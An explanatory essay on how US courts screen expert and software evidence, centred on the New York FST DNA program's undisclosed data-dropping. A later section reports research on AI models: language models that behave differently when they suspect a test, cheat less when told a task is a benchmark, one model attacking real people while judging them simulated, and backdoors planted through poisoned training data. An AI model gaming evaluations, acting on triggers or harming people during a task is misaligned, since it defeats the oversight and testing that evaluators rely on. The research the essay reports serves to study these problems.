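# Courtroom Reliability Tests and AI Tools with Hidden Conditional Behavior

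## What courts require of expert and machine evidence

In American trials, most witnesses may describe only what they saw or heard themselves. Expert witnesses may also give opinions, even about events they never observed, on the assumption that their field supplies a reliable basis for those opinions. Jurors can seldom check that basis, so the trial judge checks it before they hear the testimony. The judge decides the evidence's *admissibility*, meaning whether the jury may hear it, and the jury decides its *weight*, meaning how much it proves. Lawyers call the party offering evidence its proponent and the party resisting it the opponent. For a DNA result in a criminal case, these are usually the prosecution and the defense.

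The same screening applies to software. Prosecutors now rely on programs that interpret DNA, pick gunshots out of street noise and compare the marks on bullets, as Abebe, Hardt and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022). An analyst often presents the program's output in court as part of an expert opinion. Such a program may do well in every test it has been given and still behave differently on certain inputs, for a reason nobody in the courtroom knows. Whether the screening can address this problem depends on what judges require.

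### From Frye to Daubert

For most of the twentieth century, the leading test came from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court refused to admit the results of an early lie detector because the method had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. Under Frye, a judge could leave reliability to the scientists and "essentially count heads", according to the National Academies and Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), the standard guide for federal judges. The test is convenient, but it keeps sound new methods out of court until the field accepts them. The result also depends heavily on who belongs to the field, since lie detector examiners accept lie detectors. California, Illinois and New York are among the states that still use Frye, and because states prosecute most crimes, the test remains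 important for DNA software.

The Supreme Court dropped *Frye* as the federal test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects when their mothers took it during pregnancy. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of earlier human studies. The trial judge excluded this evidence because scientists did not generally accept these methods as proof of causation. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, did not make general acceptance the test. It told judges to decide whether scientific testimony is relevant and reliable, a role it called gatekeeping. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists".

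To help them, the Court listed five considerations, now known as the Daubert factors:

1. whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so;
2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication, which give other scientists a chance to find its flaws;
3. its known or potential error rate;
4. whether standards and controls govern its use;
5. whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

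The old Frye test survives as one of five factors. No factor is compulsory, and the Court set no maximum error rate. Courts can still apply this flexible test strictly. When the Bendectin case went back to the appeals court, that court excluded the experts again. They had done their research for the lawsuit, nobody had reviewed it, and they had not explained their method. The court held that their qualifications, conclusions and assurances alone were not enough.

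In *Daubert*, the U.S. Supreme Court also told judges to assess an expert's methods, not the conclusions. But in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court conceded that the two are not entirely distinct, and that a judge may find too wide a gap between the data and the opinion. *Kumho Tire Co., Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999) matters more than *Daubert* itself for the problem of a tool that fails only sometimes.

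A tire on Patrick Carmichael's minivan blew out, and the crash killed a passenger. The family sued the tire's maker. Their expert, Dennis Carlson, an engineer with ten years at Michelin, planned to testify that the tire was defective. He reasoned that driving on an underinflated or overloaded tire leaves four kinds of physical sign, so if a failed tire shows fewer than two of them and there is no apparent less common cause, a defect must have caused the failure. Carlson examined this tire by sight and touch. He found some trace of all four signs but judged each too slight to count. The tire also had bald patches and two badly repaired punctures. He could not say whether it had gone 10,000 miles or 50,000.

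The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude Carlson's testimony. It held that gatekeeping covers all expert testimony, scientific or not, and that judges have broad latitude in choosing which factors to use. Appeals courts may overturn their decisions only for an abuse of discretion. The Court did not doubt that experts can often recognize tire abuse by looking at a tire, but the trial judge had to decide whether Carlson could reliably determine why this particular tire had failed. Even if his method was respectable, the judge could exclude his testimony if there was no good reason to trust the method on the fine distinctions that mattered in the case.

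### Rule 702 and the burden of proof

The governing text for federal courts is now Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. In the version that the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) sets out, a qualified expert may testify if the proponent shows the court that, more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact in dispute;
- (b) the expert had enough facts or data to go on;
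- (c) the principles and methods behind the testimony are reliable;
- (d) the expert's opinion reflects a reliable use of those methods on the facts at hand.

The rulemakers added requirements (b) to (d) in 2000 in response to Daubert and Kumho Tire. Many courts then failed to enforce them. A judge would say that insufficient data or a misapplied method affected only the weight of the testimony, and would let the jury hear it. Capra (2024), the long-serving reporter to the committee that drafts the evidence rules, describes how the committee responded in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*. The committee wrote the burden of proof into the text of the rule and reworded (d). The old version required that the expert "has reliably applied" the method. Under the new one, the judge must examine the opinion and decide whether it goes further than the method allows.

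In its explanatory note, the committee gives specific guidance on forensic science. Where possible, judges should receive an estimate of the method's error rate, based where appropriate on studies of how often the method gives accurate results. Experts should not claim absolute certainty if their method is subjective and so open to error. Capra had drafted a stricter, separate rule for forensic experts. It would have required the proponent to prove, through empirical studies conducted under conditions appropriate to the method's intended use, that the method was repeatable, reproducible and accurate for that use. The committee rejected the rule, partly because it overlapped with Rule 702 and partly because nobody could say exactly which disciplines counted as forensic.

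The 2023 amendment appears to have had an effect. Mickus, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*, count arguably ten federal circuits (the regional groupings of appeals courts) that now apply the rule as the committee intended. They wrote for an association of defense lawyers, who mostly welcome stricter screening, so the count may be a little generous.

Rule 702 demands fairly little, even when judges enforce it faithfully. The proponent has to show that an opinion is reliable, which is less than showing that it is correct. According to the committee's 2000 note, printed beneath the rule in the U.S. Code, excluding expert testimony is the exception, and cross-examination remains the ordinary way to attack shaky testimony that is admitted. A judge also doesn't have to make a finding about reliability unless the opponent objects. An opponent who is unaware of any problem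 with a program can still object in general terms and require the proponent to prove reliability, but will have very little specific to cite.

Furman (2026), the committee's chair, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 applies to artificial intelligence when a testifying expert uses it to reach a conclusion. The rule does not clearly apply when a party offers the output alone or through a witness who only ran the program. A proposed Rule 707, still under study, would extend the same requirements to those situations. The committee worries that a program might be unreliable and that the unreliability would be "buried in the program" and hard to detect.

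### Three questions inside the word "reliable"

A judge who finds software "reliable" might mean several different things. Probabilistic genotyping is the most useful example for telling these meanings apart.

DNA from a crime scene often comes from several people at once. A door handle may carry traces from everyone who touched it, some of them too faint to read by hand. Probabilistic genotyping software takes the DNA profile from the scene and the profile of a suspect, and computes a likelihood ratio:

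LR = P(evidence, if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(evidence, if an unrelated person did instead)

A ratio of 10,000 means that the observed DNA is 10,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if a random unrelated person did. It does not mean the odds of guilt are 10,000 to one, because those also depend on the other evidence in the case. STRmix, one of these programs, has been used in more than 220,000 cases worldwide, according to a count by its creator that Abebe and colleagues cite.

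The method question is whether it is sound to interpret mixed DNA with a statistical model of this type. The tool question is whether a particular program, in the version and with the settings the laboratory used, carries out that method. The case question is whether the program produced a correct result on the sample before the court.

Whether a method is sound, whether a program implements it correctly and whether the program works reliably in a particular case are separate questions. In a prominent 2016 case, two leading genotyping programs reached different conclusions from the same DNA sample. Both compute likelihood ratios, so the soundness of that method could not settle which program to believe. Nor could the disagreement alone show whether the cause was the statistical models or the code that implemented them. Reliability also depends on the sample. Abebe and colleagues cite a scientific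 review that lists more than twenty factors affecting how well these programs perform, including the quantity of DNA, the presence of close relatives in the mixture and the number of contributors. A program may therefore perform very well on a mixture from two people but badly on one from five.

Requirement (c) of Rule 702 covers the method, and requirement (d) covers its application to the case, which was the issue in Kumho Tire. Neither requirement specifically addresses the tool. The tool probably falls under both, because the note from 2000 adopts an appeals court's statement that "any step that renders the analysis unreliable" makes the testimony inadmissible, whether that step changes a sound method or misapplies it. A fault in a program would surely be such a step. But the Daubert factors refer to a "theory or technique", so a judge could work through them and carefully assess the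 method without considering the program.

### A tool that is right on 99% of mixtures

Most of the evidence about a forensic program comes from validation studies, which test the program on samples whose correct answers are known. For DNA, testers can mix material from volunteers, so they know exactly who is in each sample. In casework, when the program is used on real evidence, the correct answer is not known, and a wrong result looks the same as a right one.

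A method's error rate is the share of wrong answers it gives on a stated set of test samples. A rate measured on two-person mixtures doesn't apply to five-person mixtures, so an error rate doesn't mean much without a description of the test samples.

A hidden condition is a feature of an input or a setting that changes how a tool behaves, and that the people relying on the tool have not been told about and do not know about. A trigger input is an input that meets the condition. The condition may be an oversight or a deliberate choice, so neither term implies bad faith. For example, a gunshot detector may work in quiet streets but fail amid fireworks. The fireworks are a hidden condition if nobody relying on the detector knows about this limitation. Defense lawyers who know about it can ask whether there were fireworks that night.

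Abebe and colleagues offer a hypothetical that isolates the problem. Imagine a genotyping program that is right on 99% of DNA mixtures and always wrong on the remaining 1%. They do not specify what the failing mixtures have in common. Suppose it is some feature that nobody in court knows about, so that these mixtures are trigger inputs. For a mixture drawn at random, the chance of a wrong answer is

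0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

or 1%. Now compare a second program that errs haphazardly, with a 1% chance of a wrong answer on any mixture whatever. In a large validation study on randomly drawn mixtures the two would look alike, each with an error rate of about 1%. In casework they are very different. If an analyst runs a doubtful sample through the haphazard program again, a mistake will almost certainly correct itself. The other program will repeat its mistake every time. And if trigger inputs are ten times as common in a laboratory's casework as they were in the validation study, that program will be wrong in 10% of cases, while the haphazard one stays at 1%.

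The 1% failure rate is strong evidence on the method question, since a hopeless method would not get 99% of mixtures like those in the study right. It helps less than it seems to on the tool question. The program is probably doing roughly what its designers intended, but nobody can tell from the figure whether the failures come from a statistical model that does not suit those mixtures or from a mistake in the code. On the case question, the figure provides only an average. The defendant's mixture either is a trigger input, in which case the result is certainly wrong, or it isn't, in which case the result is right. As Abebe and colleagues put it, statistical validation supports claims about distributions of instances and not about individual ones.

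The proponent can reasonably reply that every forensic method makes some mistakes and that Rule 702 requires only that reliability be more likely than not. Someone who knows nothing more about the defendant's sample should put the chance of error at 1%, which easily meets that standard. This reasoning is sound if the sample is like a random draw from the mixtures in the study. But an actual sample has a known quantity of DNA and an estimated number of contributors. If the hidden condition is tied to features like these, 1% is the wrong estimate for this defendant, and the people who would need to correct it do not know that the condition exists.

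Evidence does not have to be correct to be admissible, and a tool with a rare fault may still be better than the human judgment it replaces. The question is whether a judge applying the current legal factors of testing, error rates, peer review, standards and general acceptance can distinguish a tool whose behavior changes under a hidden condition from one without such a condition. If not, it also matters whether a proponent could reasonably be expected to show anything more.

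## How a tool comes to behave differently on some inputs

The genotyping program that always fails on 1% of mixtures is hypothetical, and the hypothetical leaves open how the fault got there. In a real case the origin matters, because it affects who could have warned the judge and whether a validation study would have run into the fault. Software can acquire a hidden condition in at least six ways:

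| Origin | Who could know of it | Where it has come to light |
|---|---|---|
| An undocumented branch in ordinary code | The programmers, and anyone who reads the code closely | A DNA program in New York criminal cases |
| Thin or skewed training data | The developer, after checking the data for that weakness | Many machine-learning systems; a worry about risk scores in court |
| An association learned by accident | Possibly nobody | An AI model that writes code |
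| Deliberate design | The designers and the people they tell | Diesel cars |
| Tampering with training data | The person who tampered | Research experiments |
| Recognition of tests | The developer, in part | Tests of general-purpose AI models |

The undocumented branch is the only origin clearly known to have affected a tool used in court. The New York program dropped some data from its calculations, and its users did not disclose this. Thin or skewed data is a long-running concern with the risk scores that judges consult at sentencing, because a court may apply a score to a different population from the one it was built on. The other four origins are known only from research or other industries. Few outsiders have been able to examine court tools, so this is weak evidence that the tools are free of them.

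### Ordinary code and thin data

A branch is an instruction that a program follows only if some condition holds. A genotyping program might leave out any measurement that looks implausible, for example. The programmer may have a good reason for this, such as preventing a crash. The condition is hidden if it appears in neither the manual nor the validation report.

A validation study can trigger such a branch many times without revealing it. Suppose a volunteer contributed to a test mixture, and the branch cuts the likelihood ratio from 1,000,000 to 50,000. Both ratios correctly indicate that the volunteer contributed, so the study counts the result as correct. In casework, the same branch might raise an innocent suspect's ratio from 0.5, which slightly favors the defense, to 3, which slightly favors the prosecution. A study also cannot detect a branch that a programmer adds after the study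 ends.

A neural network has no comparable list of rules to read. Its behavior depends on its model weights, numbers that a training process repeatedly adjusts to reduce the network's mistakes on a collection of examples. If one kind of input is rare in that collection, the network can do badly on it and still score well overall. Suppose the developer of the gunshot detector that fails amid fireworks trained it on 100,000 recordings, 50 of which contain fireworks. A detector that gets only those 50 wrong still scores 99.95%.

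Developers usually test a model on examples set aside from the same collection. In a set of 2,000 such recordings, about one would contain fireworks, and a single mistake would look like bad luck. On the Fourth of July, half of the detector's recordings might contain them. Reading the code would not reveal this weakness, because nobody wrote it there. The developer could find it by counting the recordings with fireworks, but would first have to think of doing so.

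### Associations that nobody intended

Training can also tie a model's behavior to something irrelevant to its task. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, provides a likely example. It tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and told the model who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. These descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks. With 121 versions of the description and five attempts at each combination, the model received 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts. A second language model then graded the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. The researchers ran the downloaded model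 directly, so the filters in DeepSeek's own app could not have affected the results.

Without any such description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%. Each version of the description produced 250 answers, so the Tibet version led to 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than the baseline rate predicts. That result was picked out from 121 versions, so the gap could be partly due to chance. But CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurts and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked for a web app with a Uyghur theme, and every version had severe security flaws, while a football fan club's website had much milder ones.

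CrowdStrike does not know the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this purpose may have given certain names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. If this hypothesis is right, nobody at DeepSeek chose the behavior and perhaps nobody knew of it, in which case a court order for the company's documents would not have revealed it.

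Ordinary validation would probably have missed the effect too, since standard programming tests are unlikely to mention Tibet. CrowdStrike found it by guessing the trigger, and acknowledges that political topics were fairly easy to guess. An accidental association with one manufacturer's DNA testing kit, for example, would be much harder to guess. The trigger also only made vulnerable answers more likely. Nearly three quarters of the answers for the Tibetan control system were not vulnerable, so nobody could have spotted the problem from one answer.

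### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases. They realized they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. So they used software to cheat on the official test.

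That test follows a published schedule and takes place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. The software recognized the schedule from inputs such as steering wheel position and air pressure. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes a violation notice saying that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". The car's emission controls worked fully during a test, but the software cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

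Here every ordinary drive was a trigger input, and the official test's design excluded them all. Regulators could have repeated the test a million times and seen only passes. A larger validation study helps find rare trigger inputs only if its design allows them to appear.

A disclosure rule didn't help either, because Volkswagen's employees lied about the software. According to Volkswagen's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, a manufacturer had to describe and justify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), before selling a car, every feature that sensed conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusted the emission controls in response. The agency would not certify a car with a "defeat device", which is roughly a feature that weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason.

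Quite a few people inside the company could have spoken up. When parts began to fail around 2012, engineers suspected that cars were running in test mode on the road and putting extra stress on the exhaust system. According to the Justice Department, they explained the software to two senior managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. The engineers later made the software better at recognizing a test and installed the new version in existing cars. The company told regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

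The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, commissioned West Virginia University to compare the cars' emissions on the road with their emissions on the dynamometer. The university's results, published in March 2014, showed a large discrepancy but not its cause. California and federal regulators then asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and tested the cars themselves. For more than 18 months, employees answered with data meant to suggest innocent mechanical problems. The EPA issued a notice of violation on September 18, 2015, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. A civil settlement required the company to test cars in use with the same type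 of portable equipment that had revealed the discrepancy.

The road tests worked because a car's exhaust can be measured anywhere. But if a DNA program behaved well on validation samples and badly on crime scene samples, no instrument could independently measure the right answers for the crime scene samples. The closest substitute would be to slip samples with known answers into the laboratory's ordinary work, so that neither the analyst nor the software could tell them apart from real evidence.

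### Tampered training data

A developer may also be the victim of tampering. Someone who can add material to a model's training data may be able to create a *backdoor*, which makes the model behave as the tamperer wants when an input meets a hidden condition. Researchers call this data poisoning. Large language models learn partly from public web pages, so many people could try it.

The attack may not take much material. A joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found that about 250 documents were enough. Nearly the same number worked for models with 600 million weights and models with 13 billion, although the larger models had learned from far more text. The researchers planted only simple, low-stakes behaviors. Subtle sabotage, such as making a forensic tool favor one side on certain samples, might be much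 harder.

Inspecting the training data, the obvious defense, can miss a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect of its own can create one once a developer combines it with clean data of a similar kind. In a harmless demonstration, they tried to make a small language model answer in German when a prompt contained a trigger. The model never answered in German after training on the poisoned examples alone. After training on the same examples mixed with clean ones, it answered in German to most prompts that contained the trigger and in English to all the others.

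A harmful trait carried over less strongly. With the trigger present, the share of misaligned answers (ones that conflict with what the developer wants) rose from about 7% to 16%. The result closest to forensic work involved a small program that classifies images of handwritten digits. It misread about 10% of certain marked images after training without the additional clean data, and about 60% after training with it. Images without the mark were almost never affected.

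An auditor who trains a model on only the suspicious data may therefore see nothing wrong, and the remaining data really is clean. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in larger ones. Ordinary validation would not help much, since a backdoored model behaves normally unless a test sample happens to contain the trigger. Under certain assumptions, some tampering is provably undetectable. A laboratory that trains a small model on images it made itself is at less risk than one that starts from someone else's model, because it knows where its data came from.

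### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that could recognize a test, but general-purpose language models have picked up this ability without anyone programming it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, examines new models before their release and often reads the reasoning they write out as they work. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. Some are weakening faster than expected, according to the technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

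That figure alone does not establish that the model can distinguish a test from real work. We would also need to know how often it suspects a test during real work. If that rate were also 96%, its suspicions would not indicate whether it was being tested.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by a blogger writing as cheema (2026), distinguishes evaluation awareness (the ability to recognize a test) from evaluation invariance (the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested). A model that always suspected a test but never changed its behavior would pose no problem for validation.

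There is some evidence that models behave differently when they treat a situation as a test. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during its safety audits, it found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. For an earlier model, Opus 5.5, it was 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about in which direction the choices changed, or by how much.

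In another blog post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The author did the work in a couple of days, chose a sentence that had looked especially revealing in earlier work, and calls the results very tentative.

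In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring made a large one. A false description of what was being measured pushed the results in the opposite direction from a true one. A model's behavior in a test may therefore depend more on what it infers the test is measuring than on whether it recognizes that it is being tested.

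Models can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. So believing it was in a test cannot fully explain what it did, even where it gave that explanation in its written reasoning.

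This matters if an expert uses a general-purpose model for a task such as transcribing a faint recording or interpreting a set of records. It doesn't apply to a conventional genotyping program, which runs the same calculation wherever a sample comes from unless someone has programmed it to do otherwise. Validation samples are often tidier than real evidence, and a model might detect the difference, much as human examiners can often tell when they are being tested. When tested, the OpenAI models did worse and Fable 5.2 cheated less, so without a direct comparison, no one can tell whether a validation study makes a particular model look better or worse than it is. A judge therefore could not correct for the problem by adding a few points to the error rate.

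## The New York DNA program that dropped data without disclosure

New York City's crime laboratory, part of the Office of Chief Medical Examiner, built the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) for DNA mixtures that its analysts could not interpret by hand. Two of its scientists, Theresa Caragine and Adele Mitchell, designed the program, and consultants wrote the code. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the laboratory used FST in about 1,350 cases over five and a half years, and about 50 other jurisdictions sent it samples. For nearly all of that time, the program had an undisclosed branch that, under a certain condition, discarded part of the evidence before calculating a result.

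Defense lawyers told ProPublica that most defendants with unfavorable FST results pleaded guilty instead of going to trial, according to *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases*, Pacific Standard's reprint of the investigation. In those cases, no judge had to decide whether the program was reliable.

### Validation and approval

At certain locations on a person's DNA, a short pattern repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Geneticists call each variant an allele. Everyone inherits one allele from each parent at each location, and the two may be the same. FST analyzed 15 locations. A mixture from three people can show up to six alleles at each one, with nothing to indicate whose is whose. If there is very little DNA, some alleles may go undetected and stray ones may appear.

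FST calculated a likelihood ratio for each location and multiplied the results together:

LR = LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LR₁₅

It did this four times, once each with allele frequencies for Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic populations, and the analyst reported the lowest of the four totals. The analyst also described that number in words, using a scale from the program's manual, the NYC Office of Chief Medical Examiner's *Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (2016). A ratio from 1 to 10 gave "limited" support to the prosecution's hypothesis, 10 to 100 "moderate", 100 to 1,000 "strong" and anything higher "very strong". Ratios below 1 supported the defense, on a matching scale.

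In its validation study, the laboratory tested FST on 439 mixtures of two or three people's DNA, when national guidelines recommended at least 50. It compared each mixture with the people who had contributed to it and with about 1,200 people who had not. According to the appeals court's opinion, FindLaw's *United States of America v. Dean Jones*, Mitchell later testified that in 500,000 comparisons with non-contributors, FST produced likelihood ratios that wrongly favored the prosecution 163 times, or about 0.03%. Only five of those ratios were above 1,000.

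In 2010, a panel of scientists that vets DNA methods for New York State voted unanimously to recommend FST. ProPublica reported that the panel did not have access to the source code. One member, the geneticist Ranajit Chakraborty, later said he had voted yes because he expected any flaw to come out once the program was open to the public. But the laboratory refused outside requests to examine it. When a defense lawyer asked Chakraborty in court how he would vote now, he said he would vote no.

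### The change of 2011

FST went into use in April 2011, and the laboratory took it offline almost immediately because of a problem with its mathematics. According to Mitchell, two statistical adjustments in the code could combine to produce a negative likelihood ratio, which is impossible because the ratio is one probability divided by another. This could happen when the alleles seen at a location together made up 97% or more of the alleles in a population. The calculated total could even exceed 100%, possibly because laboratories assign very rare alleles a minimum frequency, which can be higher than their real one.

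The laboratory's solution was a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, reprint its code. For each location, the function:

1. lists every allele that appeared there in any run of the sample, since the laboratory often ran a sample two or three times;
2. adds up the frequencies of those alleles in each of the four populations;
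3. deletes the location from all the calculations if the sum is 0.97 or more in any one population.

FST did not notify the analyst when it dropped a location. Before resuming casework in June or July 2011 (accounts differ), the laboratory ran what it called a performance check. *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the check compared the old and new ratios for twelve samples, two of which lost a location. The laboratory did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission about the change. In its 2016 manual, it still told analysts that data from all locations "should be used in the calculation" and did not mention the 0.97 rule.

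### How dropping a location changes the result

Because FST multiplies the ratios for the separate locations, dropping a location has the same effect as dividing the total by that location's ratio.

In an invented example, fourteen locations together give a ratio of 200, and the fifteenth, which favors the defense, gives 0.2. The total is 200 × 0.2 = 40, which the analyst reports as "moderate" support for the prosecution. If the function drops the fifteenth location, the total becomes 200 and the report changes to "strong" support. Dropping a location can also help the defense. If the dropped location had a ratio of 5, a total of 40 would fall to 8, or "limited" support.

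The laboratory considered such locations uninformative because almost anyone could have contributed the alleles seen there. This is mostly right. If the alleles in the mixture make up 97% of those in the population, the chance that a random person's two alleles are both among them is about 0.97 × 0.97, or 94%, and the location does little to rule such people out. But the other 6% carry at least one allele that did not show up in the mixture. For an innocent suspect in that group, the function deletes evidence of innocence, though this evidence is not conclusive because an allele can fail to show up.

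### *United States v. Johnson*

Defense lawyers challenged FST for years without finding the function. In a long hearing in Brooklyn that began in 2012, they had the laboratory's validation data and some of the world's leading DNA experts, but not the code. The experts criticized the program's design, including its assumption that any two mixtures with the same amount of DNA would lose alleles at the same rate. They also objected that the laboratory had tested it on clean samples, whereas real evidence degrades with time and weather. Judge Mark Dwyer excluded the FST results under the Frye test. In a later opinion, *The People of the State of New York v. Marcus Thompson*, he listed seven points that had divided the experts, none of which was the dropping of locations. Most other New York judges admitted FST evidence.

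The first court order to release FST's source code came in a federal gun case. In April 2015, police found two guns in a Bronx apartment where Kevin Johnson sometimes stayed. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for DNA on one gun and 66 million for DNA on the other. Johnson's lawyers asked for the source code, and the laboratory refused, saying it was proprietary. In mid-2016, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to hand it over. She ruled that the code was relevant at least to a Daubert hearing, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, but she barred the defense from sharing it.

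Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist at a forensic consulting firm, read the code for the defense and found the function. He concluded that the correctness of FST's behavior "should be seriously questioned" until someone tested it more rigorously. Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence days before the admissibility hearing, so Caproni never ruled on whether the discovery made FST unreliable. Johnson still pleaded guilty, and Caproni sentenced him to 28 months in prison.

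In October 2017, Caproni lifted her order at ProPublica's request. The laboratory did not oppose this, and ProPublica published the code online. The episode became an argument for opening other programs to defendants, and a New Jersey court relied on it in *State v. Pickett*.

By then, the laboratory had replaced FST with STRmix, a commercial program. It attributed the switch to a change in the FBI's standards and continued to defend FST. Its technical leader, Eugene Lien, wrote in a 2017 affidavit that he and his colleagues had not reported the modification to the state because it "did not affect the methodology of the program" and so did not have to be submitted. He had a point, since FST still modeled mixtures the same way and still multiplied the ratios together. But it no longer used all the data, and whether that mattered depended on how often the function ran and how it changed the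 results.

### How much difference it made

Matthews and colleagues ran the published version of FST on the laboratory's validation samples, once with the function on and once with it off. The version with the function off stood in for the original program, whose code the laboratory has not released. With the function on, FST dropped at least one location from 104 of the 439 mixtures (23.7%).

The researchers first compared the mixtures with people who had contributed to them. The verbal label changed in 36 of 1,245 comparisons, or 2.9%. In 24 of the 36, it moved in the wrong direction, toward excluding the person. Three true contributors went from correctly included to wrongly excluded, and one went the other way.

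For people who had not contributed, the researchers selected 40 of the affected mixtures and compared each with 700 people, making 28,000 comparisons. Five results moved to false inclusion when the function was on. Four moved from false inclusion to correct exclusion, according to the paper's text, although its detailed breakdown shows five. In that breakdown, the total number of errors hardly changes:

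| Wrong results | Function off | Function on |
|---|---|---|
| True contributors excluded, of 1,245 | 255 | 257 |
| Non-contributors included, of 28,000 | 23 | 23 |

Either way, FST's likelihood ratios favored exclusion for about a fifth of the true contributors. This was partly by design, because the laboratory had chosen settings that reduced false inclusions but also lowered the ratios for true contributors.

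Matthews and colleagues point out that 23 false inclusions in 28,000 comparisons is a rate of 0.08%, compared with 0.03% in the original study. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the original study used all 439 mixtures and this one used 40 that the researchers had selected because each had lost a location. The function can't explain the gap either, since the rate on those 40 mixtures was also 0.08% with the function off.

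They also conclude that the function skewed results toward including innocent people. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) goes further and describes a serious flaw that tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The reported labels give only weak support for this. Among non-contributors, nearly two thirds of the label changes were toward exclusion. However, false inclusions were stronger with the function on, when nine of the 23 had "moderate" support or higher, compared with five without it. These numbers are small, but an analyst would have wrongly linked each of these people to a sample.

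Mitchell, testifying on the laboratory's side, said that dropping a location generally made a result weaker, whichever party it favored. Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2020), in *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*, tested the effect by building a near copy of FST's model and applying it to simulated three-person mixtures. They found that dropping a location was conservative on average, meaning that it favored the suspect, when the location had six alleles but not when it had five.

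The effect of dropping a location also depended on the suspect's alleles. It often hurt suspects with common alleles but usually helped those with rare ones, presumably because finding a rare allele in both the suspect and the mixture is strong evidence against the suspect. So the laboratory could not fairly describe the function as a safety margin for defendants. Neither the suspect nor the analyst was told whether it had helped or hurt the suspect.

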